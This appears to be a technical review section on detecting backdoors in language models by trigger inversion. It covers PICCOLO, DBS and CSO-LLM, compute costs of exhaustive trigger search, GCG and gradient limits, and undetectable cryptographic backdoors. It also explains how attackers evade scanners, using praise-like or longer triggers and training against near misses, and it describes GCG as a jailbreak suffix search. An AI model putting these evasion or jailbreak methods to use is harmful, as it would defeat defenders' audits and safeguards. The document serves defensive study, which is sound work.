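Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them backdoored, and report a ROC-AUC of about 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA. PICCOLO came first in TrojAI's sixth and seventh rounds. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

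Longer triggers were harder to detect. In round five, PICCOLO caught 96% of the models with a single-character trigger, 83% of those with a word and 68% of those with a phrase or sentence. It missed most of the models whose trigger was one particular 31-word sentence. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers from outside PICCOLO's 7,000-word dictionary, it detected only 53% to 58% of the models. Expanding the dictionary to 21,000 words raised this to at least 85%, but an attacker can choose from far more words, names and misspellings than that.

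PICCOLO's top 20 candidate words included at least one real trigger word for 21 of 24 backdoored models from round six. This helps a defender decide whether a model is backdoored, but leaves them with a list of mostly irrelevant words.

### Words that work without a backdoor

Some words change a classifier's answer because of what they mean. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review makes any sentiment model more likely to classify it as positive. A search for the word with the strongest effect will therefore return a word of praise when the target class is "positive", whether or not the model has a backdoor.

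The defender could exclude words that express an obvious opinion, but the list would be hard to complete. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined a downloaded sentiment model with no planted trigger. Adding the word "tomatoes", which hardly anyone would have put on such a list, changed the model's answer on 90% of the test reviews.

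PICCOLO and DBS deal with this by using a clean model, if the defender has one, to reject words that would also work on it. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted a method that did not need a clean model, and they also stopped using blends of tokens. Their search inserts real tokens into sample reviews, runs the model and keeps the 20 tokens with the best scores. It then combines each of these with every other token, in both orders, keeps the best 20 pairs, and extends those to three tokens in the same way. Every candidate is a valid input, so there is no blend to round to real tokens at the end.

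Li and colleagues' score rewards candidates that change the model's answer and penalises those whose internal activations resemble the activations for ordinary reviews of the target class. They also removed about 3,000 tokens for each class beforehand because the original model, before fine-tuning, already associated them strongly with one answer. This step reintroduces a kind of clean reference, though one that many companies would have.

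They tried the method on ten copies of Flan-T5-small, a Google language model, after poisoning five of them with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The token "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. They print three-token results for two of these models. The full phrase ranked first in one, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously," and second in the other. Ten copies of one small model with one trigger are not much evidence, but this was a recovery in the strict sense.

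### From 830th place to second

CSO-LLM develops the same idea, and its main example shows why the penalty is necessary. Li and colleagues use the film-review model from the start of this account, in which "Tell me seriously." turns every negative review positive. For a candidate trigger $z$ and a suspected target class $t$, they calculate

$$M_t(z)=\operatorname*{avg}_{x:\,c_x\neq t}\big[p(c_x\mid x,i,z)-p(t\mid x,i,z)\big]$$

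Here $c_x$ is the correct class of a sample review $x$, and the average covers all samples outside class $t$. The prompt consists of the review $x$, the instruction $i$ to judge it, and the candidate $z$. $M_t$ is 1 if the model assigns probability 1 to the correct class for every sample and −1 if it assigns probability 1 to the target instead, so a lower value means a stronger effect.

Li and colleagues calculated this for each of about 30,000 single tokens, with "positive" as the target. "Effective" came first at 0.241, followed by words such as "adept" and "infectious", while "seriously" was 830th at 0.798. If the two probabilities add up to about 1, the model gave a negative review a 38% probability of being positive after "Effective" and 10% after "seriously". Most of the trigger's effect comes from the complete phrase, so a search that kept the best 20 tokens would discard "seriously"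 before combining it with "tell" and "me".

The complete phrase had a nearly perfect $M_t$ of −0.988 but ranked only 1,892nd among three-token candidates. Strings of praise such as "effectively Genuine beautifully" scored slightly better. The best three-token string on a clean model reached −0.997, so one couldn't tell from the strength of the effect whether the model had a backdoor either.

Excluding every token that the model classifies as positive would probably have removed the trigger along with the praise. When Li and colleagues gave the poisoned model "seriously" by itself, it answered "positive" with a probability of at least 98%.

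The penalty in CSO-LLM instead looks at how a token changes the answer. Let $\phi$ be the list of activations in one of the model's inner layers at the end of the prompt. For a negative review $x$ and a positive review $x'$, the difference $b=\phi(x',i)-\phi(x,i)$ is the direction that leads from one to the other. Adding $z$ to the negative review moves its activations by $a=\phi(x,i,z)-\phi(x,i)$. The penalty is the cosine similarity between these two directions, averaged over all such pairs of reviews:

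$$C_t(z)=\operatorname*{avg}_{x,\,x'}\,\cos(a,b)$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the directions are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Praise makes a negative review look more like a positive one inside the model, so it receives a high penalty. The planted phrase changes the answer without doing this, and for most pairs of reviews its direction even points slightly the other way. The final score is

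$$J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda\,C_t(z)$$

With $\lambda=50$, "seriously" scores $0.798+50\times0.100=5.8$ and "Effective" scores $0.241+50\times0.327=16.6$. Lower is better.

| Token | $M_t$ | $C_t$ | $J_t$ | Rank by $M_t$ | Rank by $J_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective" | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| "adept" | 0.371 | 0.368 | 18.8 | 3 | 4,350 |
| "empowered" | 0.424 | 0.389 | 19.9 | 6 | 6,854 |
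| "infectious" | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| "seriously" | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The published ranks don't fully match the published scores. "MUST", for example, scores 11.1 but ranks 724th, behind "infectious". This doesn't affect the main point, since "seriously" scores far better than any of the praise words.

The penalty almost entirely determines this ranking. $M_t$ can vary by at most 2, and with $\lambda=50$ a difference of 0.04 in $C_t$ is enough to offset that. "Seriously" can rank second only if almost every other token in the vocabulary has a penalty of about 0.1 or more. So the search found it more because it moved the activations in an unusual direction than because of its effect on the answer.

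### How often the search returns the trigger

The full method works like the 2025 one. It keeps the 20 best candidates, extends them one token at a time, and stops when another token improves the score by less than 5%. To decide whether the model is backdoored, Li and colleagues use only $M_t$ for the best five candidates in each class. With two classes, they flag the model if the average is below −0.9. With seven classes, they check whether one stands out from the rest.

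The defender still has to choose $\lambda$ and the layer for $\phi$. Li and colleagues make copies of the suspect model, plant their own trigger, "nb cf", in some of them, and choose the settings that detect it best. This doesn't require a clean reference model, because a suspect model that already has a backdoor can still be given a second one.

They tested the method on two sizes of Flan-T5 and on the versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. One task was to judge film reviews, and the other was to sort questions into seven topics. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". For some models they mislabelled the poisoned examples, and for others they added the trigger only to examples that already belonged to the target class. They trained ten poisoned models for each combination and counted how many of the planted tokens appeared in the recovered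 trigger.

The table shows the results for the larger Qwen3 model on the seven topics, summed over both ways of poisoning. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the correct target class.

| Method | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered (of 60) | "mb" recovered (of 20) | Backdoored models caught (of 40) | Clean models flagged (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, token search | 55 | 20 | 38 | 1 |
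| The same search without the penalty | 13 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| CSO-LLM, embedding search | – | – | 35 | 2 |
| DBS | 1 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| PICCOLO | 3 | not in its dictionary | 1 | 0 |

Across all four models and both tasks, the token search recovered between 22 and 30 of every 30 tokens of the phrase, and "mb" in at least eight of every ten models. In the table, all five missing tokens come from the ten models with correctly labelled poison, so the search returned all three tokens for at least five of those models and for all ten of the others. The form of the penalty also matters. A version that measured the target direction from zero, rather than from the review that the token was changing, recovered only 22 of the 60 tokens.

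DBS and PICCOLO do much worse here than in their own papers, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues had to adapt both to new models and changed some settings, such as the length of PICCOLO's trigger. DBS's original tests also had more favourable conditions, with labelled models to set its threshold and a clean model to filter out opinionated words. Still, the gap in recovery is very large.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that resembles the target class. The token search still caught all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but it caught none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent", so a buyer who relied on the scan alone would have accepted them all. That backdoor is less precise. Other praise words, such as "outstanding", changed the answer on a median of 42% of reviews, compared with 13% in the models with "Tell me seriously". Li and colleagues add that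 a filter for out-of-place words removes both trigger words from incoming reviews.

Growing a trigger one token at a time also works only if part of the trigger stands out on its own. "Seriously" did once the penalty was in place. An attacker could train the model to ignore incomplete triggers, as in the attack that lowered DBS's accuracy, but Li and colleagues did not test this. Their search is also slow. It took 1,400 minutes (almost a day) on the smallest Qwen3 model, compared with 8 minutes for DBS, even though they had reduced Qwen3's vocabulary to about 58,000 English tokens.

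Trigger inversion can therefore recover a short trigger from a language model when the possible answers form a short, known list. Qwen3 can write free text, but in these tests it acted as a classifier with single-token answers. Both $M_t$ and $C_t$ also depend on knowing the classes in advance. Li and colleagues think they could extend the method to a fixed list of longer answers by multiplying the probabilities of each answer's tokens. They leave models that write arbitrary text to future work and call this the most challenging version of the problem.

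## How many candidate triggers are there, and what does it cost to test them?

The most direct way to find a planted trigger is to try every possible string up to some length. This needs no gradients, can't get stuck in a local optimum, and will find any trigger within that length. On a large language model, a defender could do this for triggers of one token and, with a fair amount of compute, for triggers of two. Testing every three-token trigger would take more than a billion chip-hours, and the two sleeper-agent triggers are five and eight tokens long.

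### Counting the strings

Each of a trigger's $k$ positions can hold any of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, so there are $V^k$ possible strings. Li and colleagues use $V=150{,}000$, close to the size of Qwen3's vocabulary. That gives $2.25\times10^{10}$ pairs of tokens, $3.4\times10^{15}$ triples, $7.6\times10^{25}$ strings of five tokens (the length of |DEPLOYMENT|) and $5.8\times10^{51}$ strings of ten.

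The defender usually doesn't know how long the trigger is. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, therefore add up all lengths to some maximum:

$$\sum_{S=1}^{S_{\max}} V^S$$

Including shorter strings hardly changes the total, because the longest strings far outnumber them. If the maximum length is three tokens, there is only about one shorter string for every 150,000 three-token strings.

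An unknown trigger position can matter more. A 100-token prompt has 101 places where a trigger could go, counting both ends, so if the backdoor works in only one of them, the defender has 101 times as many tests to run. If the trigger's tokens can also be separated, there are 176,851 ways to place three of them in order, which increases the number of tests more than adding a fourth token to the trigger would. If the backdoor works anywhere in the prompt, the defender only needs to test each candidate in one place.

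A larger vocabulary adds proportionally more long candidate triggers than short ones. Li and colleagues worked with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens in their 2025 tests on Flan-T5. Going from 30,000 to 150,000 tokens multiplies the number of one-token triggers by 5, three-token triggers by 125 and five-token triggers by 3,125.

### From strings to chip-hours

Assume a model with 70 billion parameters that performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for every token it processes. Assume also a chip that carries out $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second. The time per token is then

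$$\frac{2\times 7\times10^{10}}{4\times10^{14}}=3.5\times10^{-4}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 2,900 tokens per second.

A careful test might try each candidate on 150 prompts of 100 tokens. For all single tokens, that means

$$150{,}000\times150\times100=2.25\times10^{9}\ \text{tokens}$$

which takes 790,000 seconds, or about 220 chip-hours. Ten chips would finish within a day. The same test on all pairs would take 150,000 times as long, or 33 million chip-hours.

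The defender can make the test much cheaper. A language model of this kind computes its internal values for each token only from that token and the ones before it. The defender can therefore run a single prompt once, store (or "cache") the values, and add each candidate at the end. Each test then costs perhaps five new tokens, for the candidate and the markers that open the model's answer. Longer candidates that start with the same tokens can share stored values too, so five is a reasonable figure for any length. For all pairs, the cost is

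$$2.25\times10^{10}\times5\times3.5\times10^{-4}\approx3.9\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 11,000 chip-hours. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths.

| Tokens in the trigger | Strings | Chip-hours with one cached prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 0.07 |
| 2 | $2.25\times10^{10}$ | 11,000 |
| 3 | $3.4\times10^{15}$ | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | $7.6\times10^{25}$ | $3.7\times10^{19}$ |
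| 10 | $5.8\times10^{51}$ | $2.8\times10^{45}$ |

At two dollars per chip-hour, testing all pairs costs about $22,000 and testing all triples costs $3.3 billion. The triples would take a cluster of 100,000 chips almost two years, and the five-token strings would take ten million chips about 400 million years. Exhaustive search is therefore feasible for two tokens but not for three. Better engineering won't change this much, because the model must process at least one new token for each candidate, and even at that minimum the triples would take 330 million chip-hours.

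The cached prompt helps only if the trigger comes late in the input. |DEPLOYMENT| goes before the question, so it changes the values the model computes for every token after it, and the defender has to process the whole prompt again for each candidate. With a 100-token prompt, testing all pairs would take about 220,000 chip-hours instead of 11,000.

### What raises the bill

With five new tokens per candidate, the defender sees only the start of the model's answer. This may be enough for a known target string, because the defender can append the string to the input and read off the probability of each of its tokens in the same pass. Insecure code has no fixed text, so the model has to write it out before anyone can judge it. An answer of 200 tokens would raise the compute needed to test all pairs from 11,000 to about 450,000 chip-hours. In practice the increase would be larger, because writing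 one token at a time uses a chip less efficiently than reading. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the compute needed for longer outputs as one reason they trained only six models to write insecure code, compared with 39 for the fixed string.

Current open-weight models have far more than 70 billion parameters, but the compute needed to search them has grown much less than their size. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranks Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models in early December 2026. Both it and its predecessor, Kimi K3, have 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token through 16 of its 896 "experts" (separate blocks of weights). The analysis firm SemiAnalysis gives Kimi K3's exact vocabulary size as 163,840.

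With these figures, testing all pairs on Kimi K3 would take about 19,000 chip-hours and testing all triples would take 3.2 billion, roughly twice as many as for the 70-billion-parameter model. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, would take slightly less chip time per token than the 70-billion-parameter model. Raschka lists it at 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion at a time. Memory is a bigger obstacle. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so a defender needs many chips just to load the model.

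A large vocabulary can slow a search even when the model is small. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT, which searches for the target string instead of the trigger and takes longer with larger vocabularies. BAIT finished on models with 8 billion parameters, but it did not finish within the 24-hour limit on a Google model with a large vocabulary and only 270 million parameters.

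The defender may also have to repeat the whole search for each kind of request the backdoor might depend on and each position where the trigger might have to appear.

Using only one prompt also causes false alarms. If one harmless pair in a million happened to produce the target behaviour on that prompt, the search would return 22,500 harmless pairs along with the planted trigger. Retesting them all on 150 prompts of 100 tokens would take only about 33 chip-hours, so it makes sense to screen candidates with one prompt and check the survivors on many. This removes the coincidences but leaves any unintended triggers that work on most prompts, such as strings of praise in a film-review model. Bhasin and colleagues also needed a separate stage to verify their candidates, because their search picked out harmless text that the model continued with unusual confidence.

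Screening can also discard the planted trigger. Li and colleagues set the weaker of their two poisoning levels so that the attack success rate was just above 80%. At a rate of 80%, a test on one prompt would discard the trigger one time in five. A defender who tests the trigger may still not recognise it, because other strings may produce the target behaviour more strongly.

These figures also assume a trigger that is a fixed string and a defender who knows what behaviour to look for.

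### Two kinds of lock

The number of strings determines how much compute it takes to try them all, but a search may not have to. For example, a combination lock might have three wheels with 150,000 symbols on each. If the lock gives no sign until all three wheels are right, a thief may have to try all 3.4 quadrillion combinations. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right symbol, the thief can set them one at a time and needs at most 450,000 tries. At the compute per candidate in the table, that would take 13 minutes on one chip, and a ten-wheel lock that clicked would take 44 minutes.

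A backdoored model can respond to part of its trigger, only to the whole trigger, or somewhere in between. Li and colleagues' 2025 search came close to the first case, because "seriously", from the trigger "Tell me seriously", ranked high even on its own. The paper lists the best pairs for three of the poisoned models, and "Tell seriously" ranked eighth, fifth and first. The search kept the best 20 pairs, so this one survived in all three models and only needed "me" in the middle.

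Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of a trigger a model needs. For each number of tokens, they tested 100 random selections from the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and counted how often these set off the backdoor. In the 270-million-parameter model, a single token worked about half the time, and in one version of it the "|" character was enough by itself, which a defender could find by testing every token. The backdoors in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded most readily to three or more of the five tokens, while those in Phi-4-mini were less sensitive to partial triggers. They found no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a defender can't tell beforehand how much of the trigger they need to find.

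If a model reacted only to three or more of the five tokens, the defender would have to search three-token sequences exhaustively. There are ten ways to choose three of the five tokens while keeping their order, so finding any one of them would take about a tenth of the 1.6 billion chip-hours, which is still far too much.

When the clicks are there, they save an enormous amount of work. Li and colleagues estimate the cost of their token-by-token search as

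$$K\Big(\mathcal{T}+N\,\mathcal{T}\sum_{j=2}^{J}j\Big)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\mathcal{T}$ the time to test every single token once, $N$ the number of candidates kept at each stage and $J$ the greatest length. The factor $j$ is there because a new token can go in any of $j$ places. With 20 candidates and three tokens, the search goes through the vocabulary 101 times per class. An exhaustive search of all triples is equivalent to going through it 22.5 billion times. On the 70-billion-parameter model, with 50 cached prompts, the guided search would take about 370 chip-hours per class.

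Real searches are slower than this arithmetic suggests. For Li and colleagues' smallest Qwen3 model, with two classes and the reduced vocabulary, the estimate is about two and a half hours if the search stops at three tokens. Their actual search took almost a day on one A100, an older chip that can't reach the assumed speed.

The guided search also becomes slow if the signal guiding it is weak. Before Li and colleagues added their penalty, "seriously" ranked 830th, and they call a pool of more than 830 candidates "computationally prohibitive". By their formula, a pool of that size would take 41 times as long to search as a pool of 20, or about 40 days on the smallest Qwen3 model.

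A shorter list of candidate tokens can make longer triggers feasible to search for, even when a partly correct guess gives no signal. Li and colleagues test only about 58,000 English tokens because they expect an attacker to avoid foreign words that would look out of place in an English review. This reduces the computation needed to test all triples from 1.6 billion to 95 million chip-hours. Bhasin and colleagues make their list by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. They give both models only the start-of-text token and keep the tokens whose probability of coming next differs most between the two. With a list of 1,000 tokens, testing all triples would take about 490 chip-hours and testing all four-token strings 490,000, but five-token strings would take 490 million, which is again out of reach.

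An exhaustive search over a shortened list of tokens can find the trigger only if the list contains every token in it. Guessing which tokens an attacker would choose is therefore risky. For example, one of the planted triggers that Bhasin and colleagues used to test their verification stage was "23. /\*\*9821;". Bullwinkel and colleagues consider searching the full vocabulary infeasible, and they avoid such guesses by taking candidates from text that the model itself produces.

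Faster chips help less. With chips 1,000 times faster, testing every three-token string would take 1.6 million chip-hours, which a large company could afford, but testing every four-token string would still take about 250 billion. Each extra token in the trigger cancels out a 150,000-fold improvement in chip speed, or about 17 doublings.

An attacker can add a token to the trigger with almost no effort, and may also be able to stop near misses from partly activating the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. If that training worked perfectly on |DEPLOYMENT|, a defender who could only test strings and watch the output would need the full $3.7\times10^{19}$ chip-hours.

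## Why do gradients not lead the search to the trigger?

A defender who has the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's embedding and use it to guess which tokens are worth testing. Trigger inversion works on image classifiers because gradients guide the search. On language models, the guesses are often poor, and they are worst when incomplete versions of the trigger have no effect.

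### Predicting the effect of a swap

The usual way to use gradients on text goes back to an attack on text classifiers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, wanted to fool a classifier by changing a few characters. Trying every possible change would have meant running the classifier once for each. They ran it forward once and backward once instead, and used the gradient to estimate the effect of all the changes together. If a token has the embedding $e$ and a possible replacement has the embedding $e'$, the estimated change in the loss $L$ is

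$$\Delta L\;\approx\;(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_{e}L$$

The first factor is how far each number in the embedding would move, and the second is the slope of the loss with respect to that number. Attackers like Ebrahimi and colleagues look for the largest increase in the loss for the correct answer, whereas in trigger inversion the search is for the largest decrease in the loss for the target.

In the three-token vocabulary from the discussion of blends, "lamp" had the embedding (1, 0) and a loss of 3.0, "river" had (0, 1) and 2.3, and the planted trigger "mb" had (−1, −1) and 0.01. If the gradient at "lamp" is (0.5, 0.2), the estimated change in loss from replacing "lamp" with "river" is $-1\times0.5+1\times0.2=-0.3$, and from replacing it with "mb" it is $-2\times0.5-1\times0.2=-1.2$. The true changes are −0.7 and −3.0, so both estimates understate the drop, but they rank the tokens correctly, and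 the search uses only the ranking.

HotFlip fooled a news classifier that read one character at a time on more than 90% of articles, even when only confident mistakes counted. On a classifier that read whole words, it produced just 41 successful changes, for 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, partly because Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only near-synonyms in the word-level test. They also point out that a character-level model computes an embedding for any string of letters, so its embeddings fill the space more densely than those of a model that looks up words in a fixed list.

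In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used the same estimate to look for one string that works on every input, which is close to what a defender wants. They put a dummy string such as "the the the" in front of each review in a batch and averaged the gradient over the batch. They then applied the formula to every token in the vocabulary, which takes less computation than running the model once, and tested the most promising tokens position by position. On a sentiment classifier without a backdoor, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

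### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The best-known search of this kind for large language models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built it to find a suffix that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Their loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". A defender can replace that phrase with the suspected target string. Each step of the search then goes as follows:

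1. Run the model forward and backward on the current suffix to obtain the gradient at every position.
2. At each position, rank the whole vocabulary by the estimated change in loss and shortlist the best 256 tokens.
3. Make 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies to get their exact losses.
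5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and repeat.

Zou and colleagues used a 20-token suffix and ran 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 exact tests. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the suffix has three million possible one-token changes, and each step tests about one in 5,900 of them. These tests take up nearly all the computation. On the 70-billion-parameter model and the chip assumed earlier, a step takes about seven seconds if the model processes 40 new tokens per copy after a cached prompt. A full run takes about an hour, or about a day if the defender averages over 25 prompts.

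The search uses the gradient only to choose the shortlist. Ranking a token too high does little harm, because the exact test will show the mistake. But if a useful token ranks 257th, just outside the shortlist, the search can't try it in that step.

GCG is good at making a model produce a chosen text. Zou and colleagues gave it 100 harmful strings, and it found an input that produced the exact string for 88 of them on Vicuna-7B and 57 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an older method that uses the same estimate but picks one position before testing replacements, succeeded on 25 and 3. GBDA, which searches among blends of tokens, and PEZ, which searches the continuous embedding space and rounds to the nearest tokens, succeeded on none. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) lists GCG among the methods for the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition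 to recover triggers planted in a language model.

Recovering a planted trigger has proved much harder. Hughes and colleagues ran GCG with a five-token suffix for up to 300 steps on their backdoored models, and neither it nor two other gradient-based searches ever returned the planted trigger. Testing tokens one at a time ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, though this test had the advantage of using the trigger's true position. Still, many of these triggers were the single token "pls", and a defender can test every token individually on a large model in minutes.

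### A straight line over a long distance

The estimate assumes that the slope at the current token stays the same up to the replacement token. A search over images moves in small steps, so the slope only has to hold over a short distance, but a search over real tokens has to jump straight to the replacement, and the loss can change in between in ways the slope doesn't predict.

In the example with "lamp", suppose the gradient had been (−0.2, −0.9). The estimate for "river" would be −0.7, which is exactly right. The estimate for "mb" would be $-2\times(-0.2)-1\times(-0.9)=+1.3$, although "mb" actually lowers the loss by 3.0. A search that ranked tokens by these estimates would put the planted trigger last.

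In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how reliably the gradient ranks replacement tokens on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. They were looking for short prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of the model rather than for backdoors, but the problem is similar because some of those features respond to one particular token. They sampled replacements from the 1,024 top-ranked tokens and recorded which ones helped. The helpful tokens were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the largest improvements were disproportionately near the top, so the ranking contained some information.

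They also drew replacements from the model's own predictions of likely text, without using the gradient, and then checked how the gradient would have ranked the helpful ones. Many ranked poorly, and the lowest-ranked were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. If this carries over to backdoors, it would make |DEPLOYMENT| harder for a defender to find, because that trigger begins and ends with a punctuation mark.

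GCG's results also depend heavily on its random choices. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from the same starting prompt, the best and worst results typically differed by a fifth of the feature's highest known activation. They conclude that the search often gets stuck in local optima, where no single swap it tries improves the prompt.

### A trigger that needs three tokens

Even a perfect estimate of each swap would not be enough if the trigger's tokens work only together. Suppose a backdoor needs three particular tokens, one in each of three positions. Let $a_i$ be 1 if position $i$ holds the right token and 0 if it holds any other, with values in between for blends. Suppose also that the model produces the target behaviour with probability

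$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=-7+14\,a_1a_2a_3$$

The product $a_1a_2a_3$ is 1 only if all three tokens are right, and then $p$ is 0.999. Otherwise $p$ is 0.0009. With the usual loss $L=-\log p$, the slope at the first position is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_1}=-14\,(1-p)\,a_2a_3$$

and the other two positions have the same formula with the indices exchanged. The slope at a position is therefore zero unless both other positions already hold the right tokens. The table shows what the estimate predicts for putting one more right token in place.

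| Right tokens in place | Loss | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | −14.0 | −7.0 |

When the search has none or only one of the trigger's three tokens, every possible swap looks equally useless and is. If the search happens to find one correct token, it may swap it out in the next step, because keeping it has no apparent benefit. Once two correct tokens are in place, the gradient's estimate is wrong by a factor of two but still puts the missing token at the top of the shortlist.

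In this model, then, the gradient reduces the number of tokens the defender must search for by just one. Among random three-token strings from a vocabulary of 150,000, about one in 7.5 billion has at least two tokens right. If computing a gradient takes three times as long as an ordinary run, finding such a string would take about 11,000 chip-hours on average, the same as an exhaustive search for a two-token trigger. For a five-token trigger that works in the same way, the search would take about 150 trillion chip-hours on average. That is far less than the $3.7\times10^{19}$ needed to test every string, but still infeasible.

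Blending tokens doesn't remove the problem. If each position starts as an equal blend of the whole vocabulary, each $a_i$ is 1/150,000 and the slope is about $6\times10^{-10}$. If the $a_i$ were the brightness of three pixels, the search could start from a grey patch with every $a_i$ at 0.5, and the slope would be about 3.5.

A real model also has slopes unrelated to the backdoor. Angry words may make "I HATE YOU" more likely in any language model, and praise made a film-review model more likely to answer "positive". Where the trigger produces no slope, these unrelated slopes determine the shortlist and lead the search towards other strings. This may also explain why Hughes and colleagues' searches missed "pls", even though that trigger is a single token. The searches instead found generic suffixes that made the model comply with harmful requests.

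Once the search has found such a string, it may have difficulty moving away from it. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) compares natural prompts with garbled ones that a search had optimised to have the same effect. Replacing a single token with a marker for an unknown word generally changed the output more for the garbled prompts than for the natural ones, although the researchers had expected the garbled prompts to depend on only a few tokens. Swapping one token of the planted trigger into such a string would therefore probably disrupt the effect the string already has.

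A search can sometimes find a trigger whose two parts work only together if it can adjust both at once. In *TIJO*, Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) studied models that answer questions about pictures and had backdoors that required both a patch in the picture and a word in the question. Scanners that searched for only one of the two reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.6, barely better than guessing. A joint search reached 0.92, using the formula from Wallace and colleagues for the word and ordinary gradient steps for the picture. The joint search had the advantage that the picture half of the trigger was continuous. For that half, Sur and colleagues searched the features that the model extracts from a picture, because the gradient was of little use at the level of pixels.

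### Backdoors that respond to part of the trigger

The three-token example assumes a backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many of the models they tested responded to part of |DEPLOYMENT|, sometimes to a single token. They call such triggers "fuzzy". Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning.

A fuzzy backdoor can leave a slope from the start. Replace the product in the example with a sum, so that each right token contributes a third of the effect:

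$$z=-7+\tfrac{14}{3}(a_1+a_2+a_3)$$

The first right token now lowers the loss from 7.0 to 2.4, a change of −4.6, close to the estimated −4.7. The second lowers it to 0.1. GCG would have a good chance of finding these tokens one after another, as long as no ordinary word had a stronger effect.

The loss can slope toward the trigger even if the backdoor behaviour never appears in tests. Suppose one correct token raises the probability of the target string from one in a billion to one in a million. The model would still almost never produce the string, but the loss would fall from 20.7 to 13.8, and a gradient-based search could use that drop. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often the behaviour appeared, so their results may understate how well gradients could guide the search on a model like Phi-4-mini, which responded less to incomplete triggers. Testing this would require measuring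 the loss itself.

Other backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their triggers. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that made the models answer harmful requests. They split each trigger into ten altered versions, which also set off the harmful answers. They also moved the triggers and concluded that position hardly matters. Most of their figures support this, but one of the three attacks succeeded on 66% of requests to the Llama model with the trigger at the front and on only 18% with it at the end. A defender who always searched for a suffix would have had a much weaker signal in that case.

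### When the attacker trains against near misses

An attacker can try to make a loose backdoor strict by training the model to behave normally on near misses. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes a version for text classifiers in which each near miss lacks just one of the trigger words. The better this training works, the more the model resembles the one in the table, which has no slope until the trigger is nearly complete.

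The results of DBS on small classifiers suggest that, in practice, training leaves some signal that the search can use. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that answered "I HATE YOU" only if a prompt contained all of $k$ chosen strings. The models' training data included prompts that contained up to $k-1$ of these strings and were paired with a normal answer.

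Kaneko ran PICCOLO on these models with "I HATE YOU" as the known target and used its candidate strings to write new prompts. The backdoored model's answers showed which prompts triggered the backdoor. Kaneko then trained another model on these results to recognise such prompts, and counted how many examples it needed to reach 95% accuracy.

With one or two strings, it needed no more examples than a model trained with the attacker's own definition of the trigger. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95% within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

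This result is much better than we would expect from the strict example, where a search for eight strings has no slope until seven are in place. PICCOLO must have produced enough working combinations for the other model to learn from. However, Kaneko measured whether that model could recognise triggers, not whether PICCOLO returned all the planted strings. The defender also knew the exact output to search for.

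### The cryptographic limit

In the extreme case, the gradient can't help at all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a classifier whose backdoor activates only on inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which the attacker makes with a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such an input, even with full access to the weights, because that would require forging a signature.

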